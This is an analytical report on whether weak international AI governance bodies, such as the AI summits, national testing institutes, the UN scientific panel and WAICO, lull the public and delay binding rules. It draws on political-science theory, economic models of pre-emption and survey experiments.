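# Do modest international AI bodies create false reassurance and delay stronger action?

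## The dispute and the AI bodies it concerns

Since 2023 governments have met the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with forums and advisory bodies. They have held four international summits, opened national institutes that test AI models, and set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue at the United Nations. In July 2026 a group of states led by China signed an agreement to found an international organisation in Shanghai. None of these bodies can order a company to stop training a model, hand over its records or admit an inspector. Only a small number of companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, are in a position to slow the technology down, Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

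Critics hold that a weak body can leave the world worse off than no body at all, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Few people read the mandate of a UN panel, and a summit of heads of government looks much like regulation to anyone who doesn't follow the details. They argue that people who see such a summit conclude that someone is handling the problem and stop pressing for rules. Ministers who would rather not fight a large industry can then point to the summit when asked what they are doing. Because AI systems improve month by month, a delay of two or three years could use up the whole period in which limits would have been easy to impose.

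Defenders argue that the alternative to a weak body is usually nothing, because rival powers will not accept inspection today. A strong institution needs experts, agreed terms, working methods and established contacts, which governments cannot produce in a week. After a disaster there may be a policy window, a short period when stronger action is politically possible, and governments can use it if a body already exists. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, says that one purpose of consensus-building bodies is to help begin negotiations on more stringent regimes. It also reports an objection from a scholar named Roberts that AI governance is still too immature to support a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. That panel came after almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments.

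Both claims can be true of the same body. It could lower demand for rules in years without an accident and still speed up the response when one happens. Its net effect would then depend a lot on how soon the accident comes.

### Modest bodies and stronger action

A modest body is an international institution, recurring summit or voluntary scheme that can conduct studies, hold meetings, run tests with consent or make recommendations, but cannot force anyone to act. Stronger action means binding limits, compulsory inspection or enforcement, by treaty or national law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 counts as stronger action because it places legal duties on companies.

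A measure's legal form does not determine whether it is modest or stronger. An organisation founded by treaty is still modest if its members have to do little more than pay their dues. A voluntary scheme can gain force that its text lacks if companies dare not ignore it.

The United States may have a scheme of the latter sort. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. By October, though, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, was treating the arrangement as licensing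 in practice. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy matters to the whole dispute, because the public has no good way to judge how much a framework does without reading it.

### The AI bodies

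- The AI summits met at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The host decides whom to invite; 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration. A summit can issue declarations and collect pledges from companies. It has no permanent staff and no power to enforce a pledge.
- The national AI safety and security institutes date from November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first two. They do research and test models that developers agree to share, but cannot on their own authority demand access or stop a release. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, in the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
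- The institutes' network dates from November 2024 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network compares testing methods and publishes guidance. It has no authority over developers.
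- The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its membership on 12 February 2026, with the United States strongly objecting, as LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) recorded. It assesses evidence and reports to governments. It cannot prescribe policy.
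- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes from the same 2025 resolution and is open to all 193 UN member states. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants, by Stokel-Walker's account. Governments can compare policies there and look for common ground, but the Dialogue cannot make binding rules.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and by November it had 38 founding members. It can train officials, match suppliers of AI with buyers, and coordinate standards and policies. Its agreement gives it no inspectors and no power to limit what a developer builds.

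Of these bodies, only the summits and the UN bodies include both the United States and China. China is not in NAAIMES, and India's World found no Western or strongly Western-aligned country among WAICO's founders. There are also gaps in function. *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for AI institutions into seven models. The bodies above cover scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination and benefit sharing, but nobody has yet built an international body for enforcement or emergency response.

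WAICO is the hardest of them to classify, because it rests on a treaty and is still forming. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the agreement article by article. A Council, supported by a Secretariat, decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Magliveras thinks it could one day produce legally binding principles. But its founders have so far promised that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, 孙 and 周 (2026) reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* for Xinhua, China's state news agency. On that description, WAICO is a modest body for now.

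The names in this field have also moved away from safety. The network's original mission statement, in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, promised technical alignment on "AI safety research, testing, and guidance". The new name omits "safety", and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on measurement and evaluation. Someone who last heard of a "network of AI safety institutes" in 2024 might well think its job is broader than it now is.

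### How reassurance would cause delay

The critics' claim has five steps. Governments create a body, audiences notice it, they overestimate what it achieves, they demand less action, and governments therefore act later or do less. The fourth step is the reassurance effect: demand for stronger action falls because people believe an existing measure is dealing with the problem. The reassurance is false if people believe this because they overestimate what the measure achieves. If a body does reduce the risk, some fall in demand is reasonable.

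Any of the links can fail. For example, the public may never notice the body. Most voters will not come across a ten-member network whose first guidance document covers how to choose benchmarks and log test results, though they are more likely to hear about a summit attended by presidents.

People who notice these bodies may not overestimate them. Founders do praise them in terms that could encourage overestimation. Xi Jinping called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the approval of the scientific panel "a foundational step". But such statements are poor evidence of what listeners came to believe, because people discount official speeches and some underrate international bodies.

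Public demand for stronger action may also rise. A meeting of ministers about catastrophic AI risk signals to the public that governments take the risk seriously, and many people may be hearing of it for the first time. Even if demand falls, policy may not change, because commercial pressure or rivalry with another state may have been driving it instead.

The share of voters affected shrinks at each step. To use invented figures, if a fifth of voters notice a body, half of those overestimate it, and half of those then want fewer rules as a result, demand falls among 5 per cent of voters. Legislators and senior officials are a much smaller audience and nearly all of them will notice the body, so false reassurance looks more plausible among them. However, they are also the most likely to know what the mandate contains, and so the least likely to be misled.

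Pre-emption, however, occurs when a weak measure delays or prevents a stronger one, whether or not anyone is misled. A new body can take up the time of the few diplomats who understand the subject, or give governments somewhere to send awkward proposals. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls a body an "empty institution" if its founders wrote its mandate to exclude making or carrying out policy. Such a body could pre-empt rules even if voters and ministers understood how little it did.

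The UN's timetable shows how pre-emption might work in practice. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that the only opportunity to review them comes in 2027 or 2028. A government that wants no new rules before then can use the timetable as an excuse. But Oweke added that any member state may bring a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, so the timetable does not legally prevent earlier action.

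### How a weak body would speed things up

The reply also relies on a sequence of events: the body survives, it gains staff, contacts and knowledge, a policy window opens, and governments escalate, either by giving the body more powers or by reaching a stronger agreement through it. The review that Oweke mentioned is a planned opportunity for escalation, since member states could then "potentially give it more teeth" to work on norms and principles.

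WAICO's survival is not certain. Its agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in November, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, that China was the first to ratify. The low threshold lets the organisation start early, but Magliveras warns that its future will be in doubt if few other states ratify, and that some members may then consider leaving.

A body can also survive without earning the trust it needs to be useful. CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concerns about its independence. In a crisis, foreign governments might hesitate to rely on test results from an institute that answers to one country's political leadership.

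A crisis may create a chance for stronger action that an existing AI body is poorly placed to support. A crisis in 2029 would come after the UN review. If the response required agreement between the United States and China, NAAIMES and WAICO would be of little help, since neither has both countries as members. Governments can also bypass the body and write national laws with their own experts. Even if they do use it, its defenders must still show that the same action would have come later or cost more without it.

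*International AI Institutions* observes that when talks on a control regime slow down or fail, consensus-building bodies can set informal norms in the meantime. Defenders of weak bodies see this as salvaging some progress, while critics would ask whether the informal norms made it easier to leave the talks stalled.

### Weakness and delay can share a cause

The main obstacle to testing either claim is that weak bodies are often weak because demand for strong ones was already low. Voters and governments might care intensely about one problem, which gets a treaty with inspectors, and only mildly about another, which gets an advisory panel. If the second problem still has no binding rules ten years later, the mild concern explains both the choice of a panel and the lack of rules, so the panel need not have caused the delay.

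AI fits the pattern well. Magliveras concludes that the UN initiatives cannot lead to hard law on AI and finds no discussion there of a treaty to regulate it. A critic could cite that as delay, but US opposition could also explain both the weak bodies and the missing treaty. The United States objected even to a panel of 40 experts with no powers, so it is unlikely to have accepted inspectors.

The defenders face the opposite problem. A disaster can both raise demand for rules and lead governments to strengthen whatever body already exists. The body then gets credit for a change the disaster would have caused anyway. Historians also tend to study institutions that grew more than those that faded.

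Timing helps to separate the explanations. If demand for stronger action was low before governments created the body, the body did not cause the low demand. If demand was high and then fell, while demand for action on similar problems without a new body held steady, that supports the critics. Their best evidence would be records showing that governments under real pressure chose a weak design to relieve it. In an experiment, a researcher can isolate the effect of a weak measure by telling a random half of the sample about it and comparing the two halves' support for a strong one. However, answering a survey is very different from lobbying a parliament.

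### What would count as evidence

| Observation | Whom it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cite a body as a reason not to make binding rules | Critics | They may have opposed the rules already and want an excuse |
| Public attention or support for rules falls after a body's creation | Critics | Attention to most subjects fades after a big event |
| Negotiators' records show that they chose a weak body to head off a strong one | Critics, on pre-emption | The strong one may have had no chance |
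| People who learn of a weak measure in an experiment want strong ones less | Critics, on reassurance | The effect may fade or never reach policy |
| Later binding rules adopt a body's definitions, tests or staff | Defenders | Lawmakers might have found equivalents elsewhere |
| Governments give a body new powers at a review or after a crisis | Defenders | The crisis may have done the work |
| Action comes faster where a body exists than in a similar field without one | Defenders | Governments may have built bodies where they already agreed |

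The table does not list the lack of an AI treaty, since both sides expect it, or communiqués in which a body's members praise its progress.

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 covers how testers should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make their results comparable. The defenders will have a good case if a parliament later copies those methods into a compulsory testing law and the drafters can show that this saved them time. But if ministers reject such a law because their country already belongs to the network, that will support the critics, provided that the law had a serious chance of passing.

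## What theory predicts about weak institutions and later demand

The idea that a weak law can calm the public is more than sixty years old. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) set out to explain why large groups so often stay quiet while the government decides how to regulate business. He preferred the word "quiescence" to "apathy" because an observer can see that a group is quiet but cannot see its state of mind. Edelman distinguished between two things a group may want from a policy: resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, and symbols suggesting that someone has suppressed a threat. A law can supply the symbols without the resources, and the group may still fall quiet.

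### Symbolic reassurance

Edelman developed the argument in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which the economist Arnold Kling quoted at length in Econlib's *a must read* (2010). The book contrasts small, well-organised groups, which have precise information and pursue specific, tangible benefits, with large, poorly organised ones, which have vague information and respond to symbols. Edelman thought that antitrust law, banking controls and public utility regulation served most American voters mainly as "reassurances that threats in the economic environment are under control". Because these laws kept voters quiet, he argued, organised groups could claim more for themselves than they could have without them.

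On this view, a weak law is actively harmful. Edelman also claimed that the fewer resources a provision shifts, the more publicity it gets. His example was the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. He found that it emphasized public service most in decisions that let a few owners control more of a local market.

Silence is hard to interpret, though, as Edelman recognised. People may not care about an issue, may care but think protest is futile, or may be satisfied. Only satisfaction is a reassurance effect. If campaigns for AI rules shrink in the year after a summit, the decline alone won't show which explanation is right.

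The behaviour of organised groups is also a problem for the theory. Kling applied the theory to Elizabeth Warren's role in setting up a consumer finance agency in the United States, which he thought would placate the public while the banks did as well as ever. A reader of Econlib asked why financial firms were fighting Warren if the agency was only a symbol. Another reader answered that the fight might also be for show. If we accept that answer, almost nothing the banks did could count against the theory. The US objection to the UN's scientific panel on AI is similarly puzzling if weak bodies serve those who want no rules. Perhaps American officials expected the panel to gain powers later, as its defenders hope it will.

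Edelman's examples were binding statutes in one country, and he had only indirect evidence that they changed anyone's mind. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested opinion directly in more recent experiments, published in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They found that modest voluntary programmes by firms reduced demand for strict environmental rules.

### Pre-emption without deception

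A weak measure can end a campaign even among people who fully understand it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves so that citizens will not press for a law. Political action takes time and money, so citizens act only if the law would improve enough on what they already have. The firms keep them out of politics by making them better off, whereas in the usual economic models of market entry, an established firm keeps a rival out by making entry less attractive at the rival's expense.

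An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a strong rule is worth 100 to citizens, and that a campaign for it costs them 30 and always succeeds, leaving them 70 ahead. Now suppose that the industry offers a voluntary measure worth 70 to them. The strong rule would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the citizens don't campaign. They still end up 70 ahead. If the strong rule would have cost the industry 90 and the voluntary measure costs it 60, the industry saves 30. Nobody has deceived anyone, and nobody is worse off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. A working paper by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) established conditions under which self-regulation is one.

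False reassurance also requires citizens to overestimate the measure by enough that they stop campaigning. If it is worth 20 but they believe it is worth 70, they stop and are left with 20, which is 50 less than if they had carried on. If they believed it was worth 45, more than twice its real value, they would still expect the strong rule to add 55 and would keep campaigning.

| Voluntary measure | What citizens think the strong rule would add | Do they campaign, at a cost of 30? | What they end up with |
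|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Yes | 70 |
| Worth 70, and they know it | 30 | No | 70 |
| Worth 20, and they know it | 80 | Yes | 70 |
| Worth 20, but they think 45 | 55 | Yes | 70 |
| Worth 20, but they think 70 | 30 | No | 20 |

Real campaigns often fail. If this one had only a 50 per cent chance of success, the strong rule would have to be worth over 60 more than the voluntary measure to justify spending 30, so a voluntary measure worth 40 would end the campaign. With a 35 per cent chance, a measure worth 15 would be enough. A higher cost of campaigning has the same effect, which fits Edelman's view that large, scattered groups are the easiest to quiet. Weak measures therefore pre-empt strong ones most easily where the strong ones were unlikely anyway, which is also where pre-emption does the least harm.

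An AI body that cannot compel anyone is probably worth fairly little in itself, so it could satisfy a well-informed public only if the campaign for binding rules already took a lot of resources or was likely to fail. Critics of modest bodies who think binding rules were within reach therefore have to argue that people overestimated the bodies, or that governments used them to block rules the public still wanted.

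The comfortable result in the model also depends on the measure keeping its value. Suppose the citizens correctly value the measure at 70 and disband their campaign, but its value later falls to 20. The strong rule would now add 80. But if the organisers and donors have moved on, and restarting the campaign would cost 90, it is no longer worth the citizens' while to seek the rule. They end up as badly off as if they had misjudged the measure when they accepted it. This could easily happen with AI, because a set of tests that suits this year's models may miss what next year's can do.

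Maxwell and colleagues used data on toxic chemical releases, with membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases as the threat grew. This supports the claim that firms restrain themselves under pressure. It does not show whether their restraint then prevented a law, which is the main question in the dispute over AI bodies.

Activists can also keep campaigning while they wait for regulation. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad modelled a firm and an activist group over time. If a public regulator exists, the firm restrains itself to pre-empt the regulator, while the activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. Without one, the activists boycott to get self-regulation, the most they can hope for. No regulator can act against AI companies worldwide, so the threat that makes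 voluntary restraint worthwhile has to come from national or European law.

### When a voluntary step invites regulation

A voluntary step may also make regulation more likely. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) considers a well-meaning government that doesn't know how much a stricter rule would cost industry. One firm is better than its rivals at using a cleaner but more expensive technology, and it does more than the law requires. The government infers that compliance is cheap and tightens the rule. The firm wants the stricter rule because complying would cost its rivals more.

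Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stricter rule would bring benefits of 100 and that the government thinks its cost is equally likely to be 40 or 180. The average cost is 110, so the government doesn't adopt the rule. Then a firm voluntarily meets the stricter standard. If no firm would have done so at the higher cost, the government can conclude that the cost is 40 and adopt the rule for a net gain of 60.

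The government learns something in this example only because the voluntary step is burdensome enough that some firms would refuse it. Signing a summit declaration requires almost nothing of a government, so its signature is very weak evidence of how burdensome binding limits would be. By contrast, American companies that let the government assess a model for up to 30 days before release will find it harder to argue that a compulsory review of the same length would ruin them. A company that wants no regulation has a reason not to provide such evidence.

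Denicolò's argument is about the cost of restraint, but a similar argument applies to the size of the danger. If a scientific panel persuades citizens that a strong rule is worth 150 rather than 100, a modest body worth 20 leaves them with 130 still to gain, so they have more reason to campaign than before the panel existed. If citizens had instead valued the rule at only 25, less than the cost of campaigning for it, there would have been no campaign to pre-empt, and the panel's findings might start one.

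In Maxwell and colleagues' model, citizens know what they stand to gain from regulation, so a voluntary measure only reduces what they could still gain by pushing for it. In Denicolò's model, the government is unsure what regulation would cost and learns from what firms do. AI seems closer to Denicolò's model than most pollution does, since governments have little experience of what it costs to restrain a frontier developer. Voluntary measures therefore have some chance of increasing demand for regulation, provided they are strict enough for governments to learn something about that cost.

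### How weak AI regulation can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a low safety standard can make AI products less safe. The effect comes from how companies divide safety work between them, not from public complacency, so it doesn't support the claim that weak measures create false reassurance.

In their model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer still. They share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost grows with the square of the improvement, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's system, the specialist's product or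 both. Penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rules.

In the simplest case, all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1 and the two companies split revenue evenly. If the developer brings safety to *a* and the specialist raises it to *b*, the developer earns *b*/2 − *a*² and the specialist earns *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

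Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then stop all its safety work, because the specialist must legally reach 0.49 alone and can still make a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an even split, the model's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum of 0.38 would leave the product about a quarter less safe than it would be without regulation.

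In the example in Laufer and colleagues' proof, the companies also bargain over the split once they know the rule. The developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. They proved more generally that, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will lower safety. This cannot happen if the minimum is at or above the level the companies would have reached without it.

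Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. In the same simple case, setting minimum safety levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles the level of safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company gains when the other does more safety work, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do it unless the law requires it.

The model has no voters, and its weak rule is a binding law, so it does not directly support the claim that summits or advisory panels create false reassurance. Government testing institutes offer a looser parallel. A developer might test less because it expects an institute to catch dangerous faults, but if the institute has no power to delay a release, nobody has to do the tests the developer skipped. Researchers could look for this effect in companies' testing budgets, but it concerns developers' behavior and could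 occur without the public being reassured.

### Why an existing institution can help

The defenders' best theoretical support comes from *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), in which the political scientist Robert Keohane asked why self-interested governments create standing arrangements when they could make agreements one at a time. He used "regime" to mean the principles, rules and procedures that governments share in some field, often with an international organisation at the centre.

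Keohane started from a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase. Under the theorem, parties can reach every worthwhile deal without help if the law settles who is liable for harm, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining takes no time, effort or money. World politics never meets these conditions. Keohane thought regimes could do little to create enforceable liability but a lot to improve information and make bargaining easier.

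Governments benefit from a regime if negotiating separate deals would take more effort than building a common framework and negotiating the deals within it. Suppose that a separate deal takes 10 units of effort, a deal within the framework takes 4, and building the framework takes 30. Each deal within the framework saves 6 units, so the framework breaks even after five deals. The case for a framework is therefore stronger in fields with many connected issues, such as AI. An agreement on testing methods affects what governments can agree about reporting incidents, and rules on chip exports affect both.

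Information matters because governments avoid deals when they suspect that the other side knows more than they do or will promise more than it can deliver. Some agreements may also create moral hazard, encouraging carelessness as insurance sometimes does. Keohane argued that governments need to know their partners' intentions and priorities as well as their official positions. Working-level officials learn these things through years of informal contact. Officials from two AI institutes who have compared test results every few months will have some idea whether to believe each other in an emergency.

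Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. He drew on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among large firms, in which firms need very good conditions to start cooperating closely but can then continue in conditions that would have been too poor to start in. Keohane concluded that governments with an unsatisfactory regime will usually do better to modify it than to abandon it and start again. For AI, this suggests founding even a weak body while the great powers are willing to talk, because they might be able to keep it through a period in which they could not have founded it.

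Most of Keohane's examples were much stronger than the AI bodies. The post-war trade and monetary regimes placed obligations on their members, and governments negotiated concessions within them. A panel that publishes assessments can provide better information, but it does less to make bargaining easier because governments don't negotiate within it.

Keohane also took governments' desire for agreements as given and asked how regimes make those agreements easier to reach. His theory therefore gives no reason to think that a modest body will make governments want binding limits on AI. It also does not address the critics' main fear, which is that the body could make governments want such limits less.

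### What can block escalation

Even if everyone's information improves, one government may be able to stop a body from gaining powers. Keohane noted that a regime which controls its members' behaviour has to do more good than harm for the members as a whole and for "each necessary member". Suppose that compulsory inspection of AI developers would benefit nine governments by 10 each, but leave a tenth worse off by 20 because the leading companies are based there. The net gain is 70, but the plan still fails if the tenth government must take part and nobody compensates it.

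A regime can combine several issues in one negotiation, which makes it easier to compensate a government that loses on inspection with a gain on something else. Keohane warned that this works badly when different ministries handle the issues, because the ministry that loses has little reason to help another win. Founders can avoid some vetoes by starting with few members, but limits on frontier AI would have little effect without the United States and China.

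The durability of institutions can also be a disadvantage. Keohane observed that sunk costs can keep a regime going even when all its members would prefer somewhat different rules. As in the pre-emption example, members have no reason to replace a body worth 70 to them with one that would be worth 100 but cost 30 to negotiate.

The same sums show that an existing body strengthens the incentive to seek a strong agreement only if it reduces the burden of negotiating that agreement by more than it reduces the benefit the agreement would add. Without any body, a strong agreement worth 100 with a negotiating burden of 30 offers governments a net gain of 70. With a modest body worth 20 already in place, the agreement would add only 80. If the body also cuts the negotiating burden from 30 to 5, the net gain from going further rises to 75. If it cuts the burden only to 20, the net gain falls to 60.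 Governments keep the 20 in either case, so a weaker incentive leaves them worse off overall only if it stops them from reaching the strong agreement.

Some members may prefer the body to stay weak. Keohane acknowledged that a regime can serve narrow interests as well as shared ones. A government might join for the status, training or contacts, and then vote against any proposal that would limit its own companies. WAICO's founders have ruled out unnecessary constraints on AI development, so a proposal for inspectors would probably conflict with some of the founders' reasons for joining. Keohane quoted the scholar Susan Strange, who wrote that governments in trade organisations during the 1970s exchanged "soft words" about cooperation while acting alone. Dimitrov's empty institutions are a more extreme case, because they are designed to be weak.

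Keohane wrote in his 1984 book that a sudden and severe crisis can push governments to create a regime, as happened with the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil shock. This suggests that governments can sometimes act quickly without a specialised body already in place, although they set up the agency within an existing organisation, the OECD.

In the 1982 article, however, he argued that cooperation can decline when an issue becomes prominent in domestic politics, because political appointees gain influence over it and foreign governments become less confident in what they are told. A major AI incident would make the subject very prominent. The working relationships a modest body has built might then be less useful, just when its defenders expect to need them most.

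### A break-even calculation

None of these theories specifies the size of its effect, but a calculation can show how the effects would have to compare. The one here is an illustration original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that policy windows open at random at an average rate of *L* per year, and that governments adopt a strong body in any given window with chance *p*₀. The expected wait for a strong body is 1/(*L* × *p*₀) years. Founding a modest body changes two things. Reassurance reduces the rate of windows by a share *r*, because some incidents that would have led to demands for action no longer do. The body's staff, contacts and knowledge change the chance of success in each window to *p*₁. The modest body therefore shortens the wait only if

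(1 − *r*) × *p*₁ > *p*₀.

The table uses *L* = 0.2, or one window every five years on average, and *p*₀ = 0.3.

| Case | *r* | Chance of success in each window | Expected wait | Chance of a strong body within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modest body | – | 0.30 | 16.7 years | 26% |
| Very useful body, some reassurance | 0.25 | 0.50 | 13.3 years | 31% |
| Slightly useful body, some reassurance | 0.25 | 0.35 | 19.0 years | 23% |
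| Very useful body, heavy reassurance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20.0 years | 22% |
| Slightly useful body, no reassurance | 0 | 0.35 | 14.3 years | 30% |

If reassurance removes a quarter of the windows, the body has to raise the chance of success from 0.30 to more than 0.40 to shorten the wait. If reassurance removes half of them, the body has to more than double the chance. The rate *L* isn't part of this condition, so more frequent crises shorten every wait in the table without changing which side is right.

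Whether a modest body delays stronger action depends heavily on how likely governments were to act without it. Suppose the modest body removes a quarter of the windows for adopting a strong one. If governments would otherwise have succeeded in eight windows out of ten, the modest body can only cause delay, because making up for the lost windows would require a chance of success above 100% in each remaining one. If they would have succeeded in one window out of ten, raising the chance to 14% would be enough. Critics therefore need to show that binding AI rules were a real prospect when governments chose something weaker, while the defenders' argument is strongest if they were not.

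Both the critics' and the defenders' mechanisms can affect either *r* or *p*₁. If a voluntary scheme shows that restraint costs little, as in Denicolò's model, it might create more windows, making *r* negative. Pre-emption can also happen inside a window, when a minister who opposes new rules points to the existing body and asks for time to let it work. That would lower *p*₁, perhaps below *p*₀.

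The two effects may also start at different times. A summit could reassure people within days, while officials might need years to develop the trust and methods that raise *p*₁. Suppose the body takes three years to become useful in the most favourable case with reassurance, where *r* is 0.25 and *p*₁ is 0.5. The expected wait for a strong body is then 14.5 years, still shorter than the 16.7 years expected if governments had founded nothing. But the chance of getting a strong body during those first three years is 12.6 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent if they had founded nothing. An early crisis would therefore support the critics' view, even when founding a modest body shortens the average wait.

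The calculation leaves out any good the modest body does in the meantime. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw in a model and persuades the developer to fix it may be worth having even if it delays a treaty by two years.

It also treats all strong bodies as equal. Negotiators who build on an existing mandate may finish sooner but settle for less, because they start with rules that every member was already comfortable with. Waiting 19 years for inspectors who can enter data centres could be better than waiting 13 for a duty to file an annual report. An existing body could also make the final rules stronger, if its staff have learned by then what a useful inspection involves.

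Finally, the formula measures only how many years pass before governments act, not what happens in those years. It is suited to accidents that are serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. If the first major AI accident does irreversible harm on a large scale, rules adopted afterwards cannot prevent that harm, even if governments adopt them quickly.

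## Survey experiments on whether weak measures lower support for strong ones

The break-even calculation depends on *r*, the share of policy windows lost to reassurance, which nobody has measured. Survey experiments measure something close to it, the fall in people's support for a strict rule after they read about a weaker measure. A drop in support isn't the same as a lost policy window. But if support holds up even among people who have just read about the weak measure, critics will struggle to argue that a UN panel most voters have never heard of is lowering it.

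Almost all of these experiments are about the environment. The weak measures they test are company programmes, default settings for household electricity, investment funds and one international agreement.

### Broad but shallow industry action

Malhotra and colleagues tested how companies' voluntary programmes affect voters, activists and government officials, three groups that can press for environmental rules. A programme's breadth is how many of an industry's companies join, and its depth is how far each company changes its conduct.

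Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups, including activists, from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

Breadth probably matters because a law seems clearly needed if half the companies are still polluting as before, but much less so if every company has already made small cuts. Defenders of modest AI bodies would like one that includes both the United States and China, as neither NAAIMES nor WAICO does, but this evidence suggests that such a body would also be the most likely to lower support for binding rules.

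Support can fall in this way without any false reassurance. A shallow programme reduces pollution a bit, so a strict rule would add a bit less, as in the pre-emption model. Whether support falls too far depends on how much the programme achieves.

### A replication that found almost nothing

Kim, Macey and Underhill later tried to reproduce this result in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG refers to companies' environmental, social and governance work.) They again told people that a whole industry had acted, and found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than two points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

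They also ran two preregistered experiments, with more than 2,800 participants in total, using companies' real publicity. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on bottle deposit laws. Reading the pledges had no significant effect on support for the laws. It improved Coca-Cola's reputation but did not make participants more likely to follow the company's lead when it backed or opposed a law.

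The second experiment was about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose the subject because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on it, and because opinions on an obscure issue should be easier to change. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points.

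The Coca-Cola and Walmart results needn't contradict the earlier study, because each company is only one part of its industry, and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when whole industries took part. The attempted replication is harder to reconcile with the earlier study because it described full participation.

One possible explanation is that each participant in the replication answered under more than one condition, and people may not like to change an opinion they have just given. But Kim and colleagues analysed the Walmart experiment both ways, and the change was larger when they compared each person's own answers (about 5 points) than when they compared separate groups (about 3). This reluctance therefore doesn't seem to have made the measured change smaller.

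Timing may matter more, because corporate environmental promises had been in the news for years by then, and Kim and colleagues worried that people might already assume companies were acting. Telling people something they already believe gives them no new information, so the experiment would find no effect even if that belief had lowered their support long before. Experiments on AI could miss an effect for the same reason if most people already assume that governments have it under control.

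A small overall effect can also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for regulation. They also thought the bee problem was already on its way to being fixed, which was associated with less support. The second belief is the mechanism critics describe. The first is close to Denicolò's signal, because a company that has already changed its practices makes a rule look feasible. Slightly different wording could make either effect the larger one, which might explain why similar experiments find effects in opposite directions.

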